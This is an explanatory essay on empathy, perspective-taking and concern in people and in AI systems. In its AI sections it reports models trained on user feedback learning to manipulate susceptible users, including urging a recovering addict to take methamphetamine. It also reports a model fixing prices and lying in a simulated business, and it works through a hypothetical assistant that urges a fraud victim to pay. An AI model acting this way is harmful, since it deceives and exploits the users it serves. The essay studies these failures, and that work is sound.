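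The instruction to think about an opponent's feelings doesn't test concern alone, since it also requires inferring what those feelings are. Still, opponents were most satisfied with negotiators who had received it. Which skill helps more also depends on the task. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* describes later work by Debra Gilin and colleagues, including a war game in which players chose each round whether to disarm or attack. Perspective-taking helped in that game, where players had to guess an opponent's strategy. Empathy helped more in a game about forming coalitions, where players had to judge how strongly other people were attached to one another.

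In the petrol station studies, reading the opponent well often left both sides better off. Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues (2013), in *From Glue to Gasoline*, found that perspective-taking can also make people behave worse. They varied whether people were cooperating or competing and whether they took the other's perspective. Competitors who did so were more willing to use underhand bargaining tactics, and more likely to deceive a partner and to cheat on an anagram task. Pierce and colleagues think that competitors who imagine the other side's thoughts expect to be exploited and cheat first to protect themselves. If so, perspective-taking strengthens whatever relationship is already there, whether cooperative or competitive.

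### What language models can infer

Language models have done well on written false-belief tests for some time. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a set of standard tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did badly on social blunders, often giving no definite answer about whether the speaker had known that a remark would hurt. When asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly, so it had apparently made the inference but been too cautious to state it.

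A language model's high score on a well-known false-belief test may partly reflect familiarity, because the stories and their answers are widely available online. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicted that she would think it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted this, even though she could see the popcorn.

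Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for a different weakness in *SimpleToM*. In one of their stories, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that contains mould and walks to the till. GPT-4o was asked whether she knew about the mould, what she would do next, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. It answered the question about knowledge correctly 96% of the time, but predicted the behaviour correctly only about half the time, often answering as if she knew about the mould, and judged the behaviour correctly only 15% of the time. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer and an instruction to reason about her state of mind, the scores for predicting and judging behaviour both rose above 90%. This looks a little like the result for the prisoners who could take the figure's view when asked, though the causes may be quite different.

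Tests of emotional understanding require the test-taker to judge what a person in a described situation would feel, or what would help them. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. The questions are multiple-choice, and each description contains everything needed to answer. In a real conversation, a model would first have to find out what matters to the person.

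Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested perspective-taking with a persuasion game called *MindGames*. The player has to get a simulated listener to choose a particular proposal by revealing some facts and withholding others. Picking the right facts requires knowing what the listener already knows and wants, which the player can find out by asking. People outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview by 11 percentage points, mostly because the model often failed to ask. When the researchers supplied the listener's knowledge and preferences at the start, the model outperformed people.

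Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested here, and they may not fail in the same ways. The differences between the tests will probably stay relevant for longer. Answering a question about someone's mental state, using the answer to predict their behaviour, and noticing that the question needs asking are separate skills, and a high score on the first is weak evidence of the other two.

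### Tailored persuasion and susceptible users

A system that can predict what people think and feel might also be better at persuading them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it was about as persuasive as human opponents, who gained no clear advantage from the same details.

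A much larger study found that tailoring matters less than this suggests. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Tailoring added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with information, had much larger effects, but also made its claims less accurate. So at least in political arguments, a model can be very persuasive with little information about its listener.

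Tailoring can matter more when the system chooses whom to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2025 conference paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users would rate manipulative or harmful replies highly. The trained model told one of them, a recovering addict, to take some methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else.

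Suppose a model is rewarded for user approval, and manipulation gains *g* in approval from a susceptible user but loses *c* with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everybody increases total approval only when 0.02*g* is greater than 0.98*c*, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. A model that can tell users apart can manipulate only the susceptible ones and avoid the loss, so any gain increases its reward. Training therefore gives the model an incentive to identify susceptible users, even if it never rewards that ability directly.

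This also makes the behaviour hard to find. A tester who talks to the model like an average user will see the normal replies, and the trained models did not stand out on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

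## Why predicting people gives no motive to help them

The model that learned to manipulate susceptible users did not misread them. Training had rewarded approval, so a more accurate picture of a user's state of mind would only have helped it win more approval. The same reasoning applies to any system that predicts people:

1. A predictor of people takes a situation and a possible action, and returns how people are likely to respond.
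2. Predictions alone don't settle what to do. To choose an action, a system also needs a ranking of outcomes, which is some rule that makes one outcome count as better than another.
3. The same predictor works with any ranking. What a frightened woman will do if someone tells her to pay is a fact about her, whatever the system wants to happen to her.
4. Better prediction therefore helps a system get whatever it already ranks highly, and gives it no reason to rank things differently.

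If P is the predictor and U is the ranking, the system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Perspective-taking improves P. Empathic concern is a matter of U, since a system has it only if another person's welfare counts for something there. People with psychopathic traits who infer beliefs well but care little about victims roughly fit this picture.

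### The debt notice in numbers

Suppose the fraudster will accept 500 euros tonight as a first instalment, and will pay the assistant's operator a 100-euro fee if the woman transfers it. The assistant predicts a 70% chance that she will pay if it urges her to. If it tells her the notice is a fraud, she keeps her money and the operator gets nothing.

An assistant that counts only fees expects 0.7 × 100 = 70 euros from urging her to pay and 0 from telling the truth, so it urges her to pay. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 500 = 350 euros, but that doesn't affect its choice. A different assistant might subtract *w* times her expected loss from its expected fees, where *w* is the weight it gives one euro of her loss relative to one euro in fees.

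| Weight on her loss | Value of urging payment | Value of telling the truth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 70 | 0 | Urge payment |
| w = 0.1 | 70 − 35 = 35 | 0 | Urge payment |
| w = 0.5 | 70 − 175 = −105 | 0 | Tell the truth |
| w = −0.1 | 70 + 35 = 105 | 0 | Urge payment |

The assistant tells the truth once *w* exceeds 0.2. The last row shows a spiteful assistant, which counts her loss as a small gain. All four assistants use the same prediction of what she will do.

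Suppose the assistant gets better at predicting frightened people and finds a wording that persuades her with probability 0.7, where its best wording used to work with probability 0.5. For the assistant that counts only fees, the expected fee rises from 50 to 70, while her expected loss rises from 250 to 350. Further improvement in prediction would not change whether the assistant urges her to pay. If *p* is the probability that she pays, urging payment is worth *p* × (100 − 500*w*), and whether that is above or below zero depends only on *w*.

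An assistant that cares about her can use the same skill to help her. The example assumes that the truth always convinces her, but a blunt warning might leave a 0.4 chance that she pays anyway, and one suited to how she is likely to react only 0.1. The better warning would cut her expected loss from 200 to 50. Concern can be less effective without good prediction, so a developer who wants a helpful assistant needs both.

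However, the argument treats P and U as separate parts. A system that learns both to predict and to value from the same experience might not keep them separate, and the main objections are based on this possibility.

### Could concern come free with learning?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge accepts that predicting people is not enough to produce empathy. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would model people superbly but feel nothing if it hurt them. But AIXI can look up the reward for any situation it imagines, while brains and many AI systems have to learn a model that guesses the reward. Millidge thinks these guesses will tend to extend to what happens to other people.

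He describes the brain as receiving only a few basic reward signals, such as pain, or food when hungry, while learning a very detailed model of the world. In that model, each situation has its own code, a pattern of activity somewhat like a neural network's activations. The reward model learns to predict reward from these codes. Since nobody experiences every situation, the reward model estimates the reward for a new one from the rewards of situations with similar codes.

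An efficient world model would use one concept of pain for everybody. A model that kept "my pain" and "her pain" separate, and did the same for every other concept, would need at least twice the storage and twice the data. So the model will probably represent the two similarly, and a reward model that has learned that the agent's own pain is bad will predict that hers is bad too. This prediction is wrong about reward, because her pain doesn't hurt the agent. But the agent uses these predictions to plan, so it will try to prevent her pain even though its basic rewards are entirely selfish.

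A toy reward model makes the mechanism easier to see. It predicts reward as

*a* × (someone is in pain) + *b* × (I am in pain)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose the agent has only ever met its own pain, with a reward of −10 each time. Any *a* and *b* that add up to −10 fit this experience. Ordinary training that starts both at zero changes them by equal amounts, so it ends with −5 for each. When the agent first sees someone else in pain, it predicts a reward of −5. It minds her pain half as much as its own, and an assistant with a comparable attitude to her money would have *w* = 0.5 and tell her the truth.

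In Millidge's account, this spillover produces the motive to help. He attributes contagion to a similar mistake in another predictor, which learns when to flinch or brace for pain. When that predictor detects someone else's pain, it prepares the observer's own body for pain.

Millidge predicts from the theory that empathy should be stronger towards others who resemble the agent, that it should vary by degrees, and that nearly all mammals should show some. He reports that people do empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans. Batson, by contrast, thinks that people can feel concern for anyone whose welfare they value, even someone quite unlike them, and that this concern does not come from seeing themselves in the other person. Both views could be partly right, since similarity might strengthen a first reaction without being necessary for concern.

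If similarity does matter, it is an unreliable basis for an AI system's concern for humans. Millidge points out that a system trained on human text and tasks may understand human experience well, which could bring the codes closer together. But a system running in a distributed data centre has no human-like body, which could keep the codes apart.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar suggestion on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said he thinks humans feel empathy for animals because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he called the most efficient way to model them. He wants companies to build AI that cares about sentient life, and thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient.

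Efficiency is a good reason to expect shared circuits, but it only explains why they would help with prediction. A fraudster could use his own capacity for fear to work out what would frighten the woman, then use the result to get her money. Later in the interview, Sutskever called it a mystery how evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing. The genome could easily connect reward to a smell, since there are sensors for chemicals, but no sensor detects social standing. He suggested that evolution made people care about activity at fixed locations in the brain, then rejected the idea because children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. He was talking about social desires, but the same puzzle arises for empathy, since something has to make the agent care about the output of a shared circuit.

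### Tofu and feta

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Steven Byrnes replied to Millidge with the example of tofu and feta. Adults who have tasted both have a separate opinion of each, so liking tofu doesn't make them like feta. This is true even though both are foods, look alike and are easy to pick up with a fork, which by Millidge's reasoning should put their codes close together.

Byrnes thinks the same is true of "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". Only the first fills Byrnes up. A world model that predicts well has to represent the difference, so the reward model can use that difference too. Each time the reward model predicts a pleasant taste because Ahmed is eating, no taste arrives, and learning corrects the mistake.

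In the toy model, the agent sees another person's pain, predicts −5 and gets 0. Training corrects this error by moving *a* towards zero, and it moves *b* towards −10 so that the prediction for the agent's own pain stays right. Once *a* is between −2 and zero, the agent gives her pain less than a fifth of the weight it gives its own. This corresponds to *w* falling below 0.2, where the assistant goes back to urging her to pay. With enough experience of both kinds of pain, *a* reaches zero.

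Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, and that the overlap between the codes lasts, because the brain will go on using the same concept of tofu whoever is eating it. He thinks evolved social instincts may use this overlap, and he leaves open the possibility that some specific mechanism keeps the brain from unlearning the spillover. But he claims that without such a mechanism, the overlap has no lasting effect on what a person wants.

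He also admits that he still cringes a bit when he sees someone get punched in the stomach, which looks like a spillover that learning never removed. He explains that a needless cringe does almost no harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a punch, it makes sense to tense up every time, even with about fifty false alarms for each real punch. So learning barely corrects such errors. An error that changes a person's decisions does more harm and should disappear faster. This matters for the debt example, where telling the truth costs the operator an expected 70 euros each time.

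Byrnes had made the same objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate instead of tofu. He considered whether regularisation, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a model small, might preserve the spillover, but couldn't see how. In the toy model it would preserve only a little. If the agent's own pain and other people's come up equally often, the remaining spillover is always smaller than the error the penalty causes in predicting the agent's own pain. The agent would therefore have to misjudge its own pain badly to mind other people's very much.

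### What is left of the disagreement

Millidge largely accepted that this kind of learning happens. He said that people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they see often. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain may use the spillover signal before learning removes it. Another brain region could check whether the person in pain is a friend or an enemy, then issue a reward that makes their pain unpleasant, leading to sympathy, or enjoyable, leading to schadenfreude.

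This is a reasonable account of brains, but it removes most of the original claim's promise for AI. Whether the agent wants to help or harm now depends on the second region, and someone would have to build its equivalent. Another commenter argued that learning might leave a harmless flinch in place but would remove any tendency to change one's plans because of it. Millidge agreed in part, and said that what an AI system does with the signal will depend on its reward function and training data. He now presents the spillover as something developers could build on, for example by editing a system's internal codes so that the spillover extends to humans.

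Neither essay tests the theory on a trained network, though such a test should be possible. Researchers could train a simulated agent with a learned reward model among other agents, and track how much reward the model predicts when another agent gets hurt. If Byrnes is right, the prediction should start out clearly negative and move toward zero as the agent gains experience.

Language models provide some indirect evidence on how close the codes for self and other are. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along nearly perpendicular directions. The two sets of directions have much the same internal structure, with similar emotions close together in each. The model therefore seems to keep two copies of the kind Millidge considered wasteful. A simple reward model that had learned to avoid "desperate" in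 one set would hardly respond to it in the other. The separation isn't complete, though, because the directions for characters in third-person stories were close to those for the current speaker. The experiment counts somewhat against spillover between the two sides of a conversation, where an assistant would need it, but it didn't involve a reward model.

### Simulation that fits any motive

Byrnes thinks the lasting overlap is real but comes with no particular motive. He calls the process "empathetic simulation". *Against empathy-by-default* gives the example of someone nobody would call empathetic, who is very good at putting herself in another person's shoes and uses this skill to capture, imprison and torture them.

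*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series on brain-like AI, describes a fast version of this process. Over a lifetime, one of the brain's predictors learns to send a cringe signal in response to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons, so the predictor sends a weaker cringe signal. This happens involuntarily, within a fraction of a second. The older parts of the brain that issue rewards can detect this signal, although they can't detect a concept such as "he is in pain".

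The signal's effect depends on the circuit that receives it. An envy circuit might punish the observer when someone else seems happy and the observer isn't. In schadenfreude, another person's misery is rewarding. An angry person may get angrier on noticing that the other person is calm. Byrnes suspects that nearly all social instincts, kind and cruel, use these brief simulations. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit that turns them into compassion or spite, depending on whether one likes the other person. The section on modelled social instincts discusses this circuit.

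A commenter on his reply to Millidge describes chuckling as he imagines an opponent's dismay when he turns a strategy game around at the last minute, but feeling a bit sorry for an opponent who is trying hard and has no chance. He simulates the opponent in both cases, and doubts that a more accurate simulation would change his reaction.

Byrnes distinguishes this from ordinary empathy, in which the observer's feelings come to match the other person's and stay that way for a while. He calls ordinary empathy "inevitably prosocial", which seems too strong, because by his own account someone who comes to feel another person's misery may want either to help or to shut the sufferer out. He is describing emotional contagion, and wanting to shut someone out is typical of personal distress.

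### Kindness that pays

An agent with no concern for others could still learn to be nice because people are nice in return. Another commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that this explains some human empathy. A small child depends on other people, so their well-being predicts the child's own, and being kind still benefits the child in most places the child later goes.

Byrnes answered that people readily drop habits that are no longer useful. As a child he never drove a car, because it was illegal and dangerous. When he was old enough, he started driving without hesitation and no longer felt that it was wrong. If kindness were only a useful habit, people would drop it just as easily once it stopped being useful. The commenter replied that kindness rarely stops being useful, which is a fair point about most of human life.

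An agent that is honest only because honesty is profitable may become less honest as its perspective-taking improves. Suppose that urging the woman to pay gains the operator 70 euros but carries a 0.2 chance of a complaint that costs 500 euros. The expected return is 70 − 100 = −30 euros, so even an assistant that cares only about money would tell her the truth. Now suppose it learns to recognise people who almost never complain. For someone with a 0.02 chance of complaining, the expected return is 70 − 10 = 60 euros, so it urges that person to pay.

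### Does human text bring human concern with it?

Language models pose a different problem for the argument, because they learn to predict people from text people wrote. Much of that text comes from people who cared about someone. A model that learns how they write might also acquire their values.

Byrnes accepts part of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that systems that search for actions to maximise some objective will be ruthless by default, but he exempts systems that imitate people, since most people aren't ruthless. He also points out that a language model can directly output the next word it predicts, while a brain can't turn predictions into actions this way. When a person predicts what someone else will say, they predict sounds, but to say the same thing they have to send commands to their throat muscles.

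A pure text predictor therefore has no ranking of outcomes of its own. It does what the people it imitates would do, so in effect it uses their ranking. This is an exception to the argument's second step. But the training text comes from many kinds of people, who want different things. If the woman's message appears in the transcript of a debt-advice helpline, the likely continuation is a warning about fraud, while in the transcript of a fraudster's phone call it is more pressure. Predicting either continuation well requires an understanding of her fear.

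In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe language models at their employer, Anthropic, in much this way. Initial training on text, or pre-training, produces something like an author who can write many characters. Further training, or post-training, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, some of the characters learned from the text care about other people, and post-training strongly influences whether the Assistant is one of them.

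They also report an experiment that compares a model before and after this further training. The prompt was a user's message offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. For heads, the task was to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and for tails, to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based on usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

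The pre-trained model had learned a lot about people, but showed no preference here for a world without poisoned water. That fits the argument, but it is weak evidence, since 50% is also the correct prediction for a fair coin. The result also doesn't show that the characters this model writes don't care. More surprisingly, the post-trained model's preferences changed its prediction, even though it was only supposed to predict a coin. So P and U are less separate in a real language model than in the formula.

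Other evidence shows how easily training can select a different character. Betley and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, whereas someone who inserts them on request is just following instructions. Wang and colleagues examined the activations of a version of GPT-4o that had changed in this way. They found that a feature strongly involved in the bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text.

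According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that models behaved better after further training if their pre-training text included more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems, and worse if it included more descriptions of badly behaved ones. So the objection is partly right, because human text makes concern available to a model and probably easier to train than it would be from scratch, but it also makes malice available in the same way.

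### Portraying a caring character and being disposed to act as one

A language model's warm replies to a distressed user are good evidence only that it can portray concern, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. Finding out whether the model is disposed to act on the user's behalf requires observing what it does when acting kindly requires giving something up, or when nothing in the conversation calls for a kind character.

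A model's stated preferences are only slightly better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into scores like chess ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about some of the activities raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. So representations of human emotion affect what the model says it prefers, which supports the idea that it draws on human text for its values. But a model merely playing a decent character would give the same answers.

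The debt example suggests a better test, one that doesn't depend on the tone of the assistant's replies. A researcher could keep the woman's possible loss at 500 euros and gradually raise the operator's fee until the assistant stops warning her and urges her to pay. If it switches at a fee of 100 euros, its *w* is 100/500 = 0.2, and if it switches at 400, its *w* is 0.8. An assistant that warns her at every fee may have a high *w* or a rule against helping with fraud. The researcher could find out which by trying harmful requests that no rule covers.

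Tone could even be misleading. Marks and colleagues describe a possible mechanism they call a router. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters depending on which one holds a particular user's attention. None of the characters would need to have engagement as a goal, and one might be very caring. If the training rewarded fees instead, the router could select the kindest character for the woman because she is more likely to pay when someone kind tells her to. Marks and colleagues don't claim to have found such a mechanism.

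It is unclear how long a character learned from text will continue to govern behaviour. Byrnes expects that systems that go far beyond human knowledge will have to rely on searching for whatever achieves an objective, and that this search will crowd out what they learned by imitation. One commenter objected that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character, but they didn't find that their model predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

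Instructions can already make a model behave very differently. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with orders to maximise profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing a ruthless businessman because the task seemed to call for one, but in a real negotiation the lies would harm the other side either way. Researchers should therefore measure *w* both with and without an instruction to make money.

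## Empathic concern: wanting another to be better off

It is hard to measure how much people value someone else's welfare, because almost any act of kindness could also benefit the person who does it. By 2009, Daniel Batson and other researchers had been working on this problem for 35 years. They usually removed one selfish reason for helping and checked whether people who felt concern still helped.

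### Batson's definition

Batson defines empathic concern as an emotion directed towards someone in need, which arises from how that person seems to be doing and is "congruent" with it. "Congruent" means that the feeling is bad when things seem to be going badly for the other person and good when they seem to be going well. It doesn't have to match what the other person feels. In *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) gives the example of a drug addict who is euphoric after another hit. A concerned observer would worry about her rather than share her euphoria.

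The empathy-altruism hypothesis, which Batson and Shaw (1991) defend in *Evidence for Altruism*, holds that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. A clerk who can't stand the crying of the woman with the debt notice may also want her to be better off, but only so that she stops crying.

The two kinds of goal lead to different behaviour when helping would do harm. In an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, helping someone brought a short-term benefit, but half the participants learned that it could also cause long-term harm. In that half, people whom the researchers had led to feel concern helped less than the others. If concern were just an urge to help, it should have made them help more.

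Batson has also tested his view that concern doesn't depend on similarity. In a 2005 experiment, he and his colleagues had female students read about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

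Batson concludes that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. That may be right, but people may have felt more concern for a small child with a broken leg than for a student with one simply because the child needs more help. His account also makes it a little odd that the puppy drew less concern than the adult dog. The results do count against the idea that concern depends mainly on seeing oneself in the other, which would be good news for anyone hoping a machine could care about people.

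### The escape experiment

In 1981, Batson and colleagues tested whether people who feel concern help in order to end their own discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the procedure:

1. A student watched what she thought was a live video of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actor and the video was a recording.
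2. The student had already read a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests. The researchers had written it to be either very similar to the student's own answers, to produce more concern, or very different.
3. After two rounds, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant running the session wondered whether the observer might take her place.
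4. The researchers had told some students that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more rounds. They told the others that they could leave.

There were 44 women in the experiment, 11 in each condition. The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks for Elaine.

| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (less concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine very similar (more concern) | 91% | 82% |

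The reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *B* the benefit to Elaine, and *w* the weight the observer gives to that benefit. Let *e* be the discomfort the observer will go on feeling if she refuses. She helps when

*wB* + *e* > *c*

Leaving brings *e* close to zero, so an observer who cares nothing for Elaine (*w* = 0) has no reason to take the shocks if she can leave. If she has to stay, she might take them to avoid watching eight more rounds. This fits the top row, where helping fell from 64% to 18% when leaving was easy. If *wB* is greater than *c*, the observer will help whether or not she can leave, which fits the bottom row.

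The groups were very small, and the difference between 91% and 82% is one student. But Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments, which used two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments with this logic.

In 1983, Batson and colleagues designed an experiment to break this pattern by telling participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of concern now helped less when they could leave. The inequality predicts this if *c* has risen above *wB*, because the decision then depends on *e* again. People can therefore feel real concern and still not help if they have a strong enough reason not to.

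### Other reasons to help

The escape experiments assume that leaving ends the discomfort, but it may not for someone who feels strong concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of your mother's distress, which might still trouble you after you left the room. If the concerned students expected to keep thinking about Elaine, they had no easy escape from their discomfort in either condition, and they could have helped for their own relief.

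Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easy people expected it would be to stop thinking about the other person. People who felt more concern still helped more when they expected this to be easy. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter on the objection, describes two such experiments, and both supported the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

Another possibility is that people help to avoid disapproval, and expect more of it when the other person's need is touching. In 1986, Jim Fultz, Batson and others had students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer who hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some students to read objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. Some students believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they declined to meet her, while the researchers took great care to convince the rest that nobody would know. The students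 then said how much time they would spend with her, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (more than ten hours).

| Average offer | Others would know | Nobody would know |
|---|---|---|
| Read objectively | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Imagined how Janet felt | 1.71 | 2.44 |

People offered less when others would know, whereas fear of disapproval should have made them offer more. A reader points out in notes on adambrown.info that this result is also odd if people help out of concern, because privacy should then have made little difference.

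The experiment has only partly held up. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough stated their predictions in advance and repeated it with 280 undergraduates in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?* (2024). Neither the instruction to imagine the other person's feelings nor the promise of privacy significantly affected how much time students offered. Students who reported more concern offered more time, but those who reported more personal distress did not.

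McCauley and colleagues also found that students who strongly agreed with a principle of caring for people in need offered more time mainly when nobody would know, while those who tended to display their moral qualities to others offered more mainly when their choice was public. Changing the audience can therefore reveal a motive even when, as here, it has no significant effect on the average student.

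Other large studies have had similar results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues that clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments with 1,188 people in which attempts to increase empathy did not affect how well people learned to make choices that benefited someone in need. It is fairly well established that concerned people tend to help, but less certain that instructing people to imagine someone's feelings will make them more helpful.

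Prinz suggests that people may help from a mixture of motives, because imagining someone's suffering makes them expect to feel guilty if they refuse and good about themselves if they agree. Batson has tested these two explanations only separately. If either motive is enough to make people help, they will still help when an experiment removes the other, and each experiment will seem to rule out the motive it removed. Prinz is right that this is a gap, and it would be very hard to design an experiment in which a kind act brought neither satisfaction nor relief from guilt.

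Some psychologists also argue that people who feel concern for someone partly merge that person with their sense of self, and that helping is therefore self-interested. The next section covers this explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Batson's case as impressive but not conclusive, and adds several rival explanations that he has hardly tested. Participants who believe in an all-knowing God never think they are anonymous, even when the experimenter uses sealed envelopes. People may also help because they want to follow a norm for its own sake, which is neither selfish nor concern for anyone in particular. Or they may help from habit, because helping benefited them in the past, even when it no longer does.

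Toddlers may also help out of habit. Felix Warneken and colleagues found that children of about 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy to do it. Other experiments showed that children help without a reward or a parent in the room, but someone may have praised them for helping before. Similarly, any AI system rewarded for kind behaviour in training may go on being kind when no reward is available, even if no one's welfare is among its goals.

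### Training shared feeling and training compassion

If sharing a feeling and being concerned are different processes, practising one should have different effects from practising the other. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues tested this in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014). They trained 25 women first to share the feelings of suffering people, and then to respond with compassion, here meaning warmth and care. Each training was a six-hour course with practice at home. A comparison group of 28 women took matching courses in memory skills.

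The researchers scanned the women's brains while they watched videos of people suffering.

| | Mood during the videos | Regions that became more active |
|---|---|---|
| After training in shared feeling | More negative | Anterior insula, anterior midcingulate cortex |
| After compassion training | More positive, and the rise in negative feeling reversed | Ventral striatum, pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, medial orbitofrontal cortex |

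Earlier studies had linked the first set of regions to empathy for pain. The second set did not overlap with the first. In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (2013), Klimecki and colleagues linked a similar network to positive feelings and affiliation.

These results call for caution because the researchers didn't assign the women to the groups at random, and the compassion course always came second. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the women practised for an average of 99 minutes a day during the first course and 66 during the second, but that those who practised more did not show larger effects. The women also knew what each course was supposed to make them feel, which could easily have influenced their reports.

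Mood and brain activity can't show whether anyone became more helpful, either. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, measured helping directly and found that people helped more in a computer game after a short compassion course. Compassionate feelings rose significantly only in the group that took it, but the difference between that group and a memory-training group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

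Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former scientist, helped prompt the researchers' interest in compassion. The psychologist Paul Bloom tells the story in a 2014 essay for Boston Review. When Ricard meditated on compassion for people who were suffering, brain scans did not show the activity that usually appears when people think about others' pain. He described a warm, positive state and a strong wish to help. When the researchers asked him to share the suffering instead, that activity appeared, and he soon found the experience intolerable and felt close to burnout.

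Batson's definition implies that concern should feel bad when the other person is doing badly, but both Ricard and the women in the study felt better. The wish to help apparently doesn't depend on a particular kind of feeling. But a pleasant feeling also gives people a selfish reason to be compassionate, so we can't tell from the training studies whether the other person's welfare is their ultimate goal.

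### The case against shared feeling

Bloom and Prinz both argue that empathy is a poor moral guide. By "empathy" they mean feeling what one takes another person to be feeling, and both view concern or compassion more favourably. Bloom objects that shared feeling favours attractive people and people like oneself, and that it is evoked by individuals rather than numbers, so one named child can move people more than a hundred anonymous deaths. A policy such as vaccination can harm people who are easy to picture and benefit people who are not, and he thinks empathy makes it harder to compare these effects fairly.

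Bloom used to think that empathy was at least good for close relationships, but he now doubts this too. An older relative of his with cancer got the most from doctors who took time to understand his situation but stayed calm when he was anxious. Bloom argues that someone whose friend's child has drowned can love the friend and want to help without feeling the same anguish. He also cites a review in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression.

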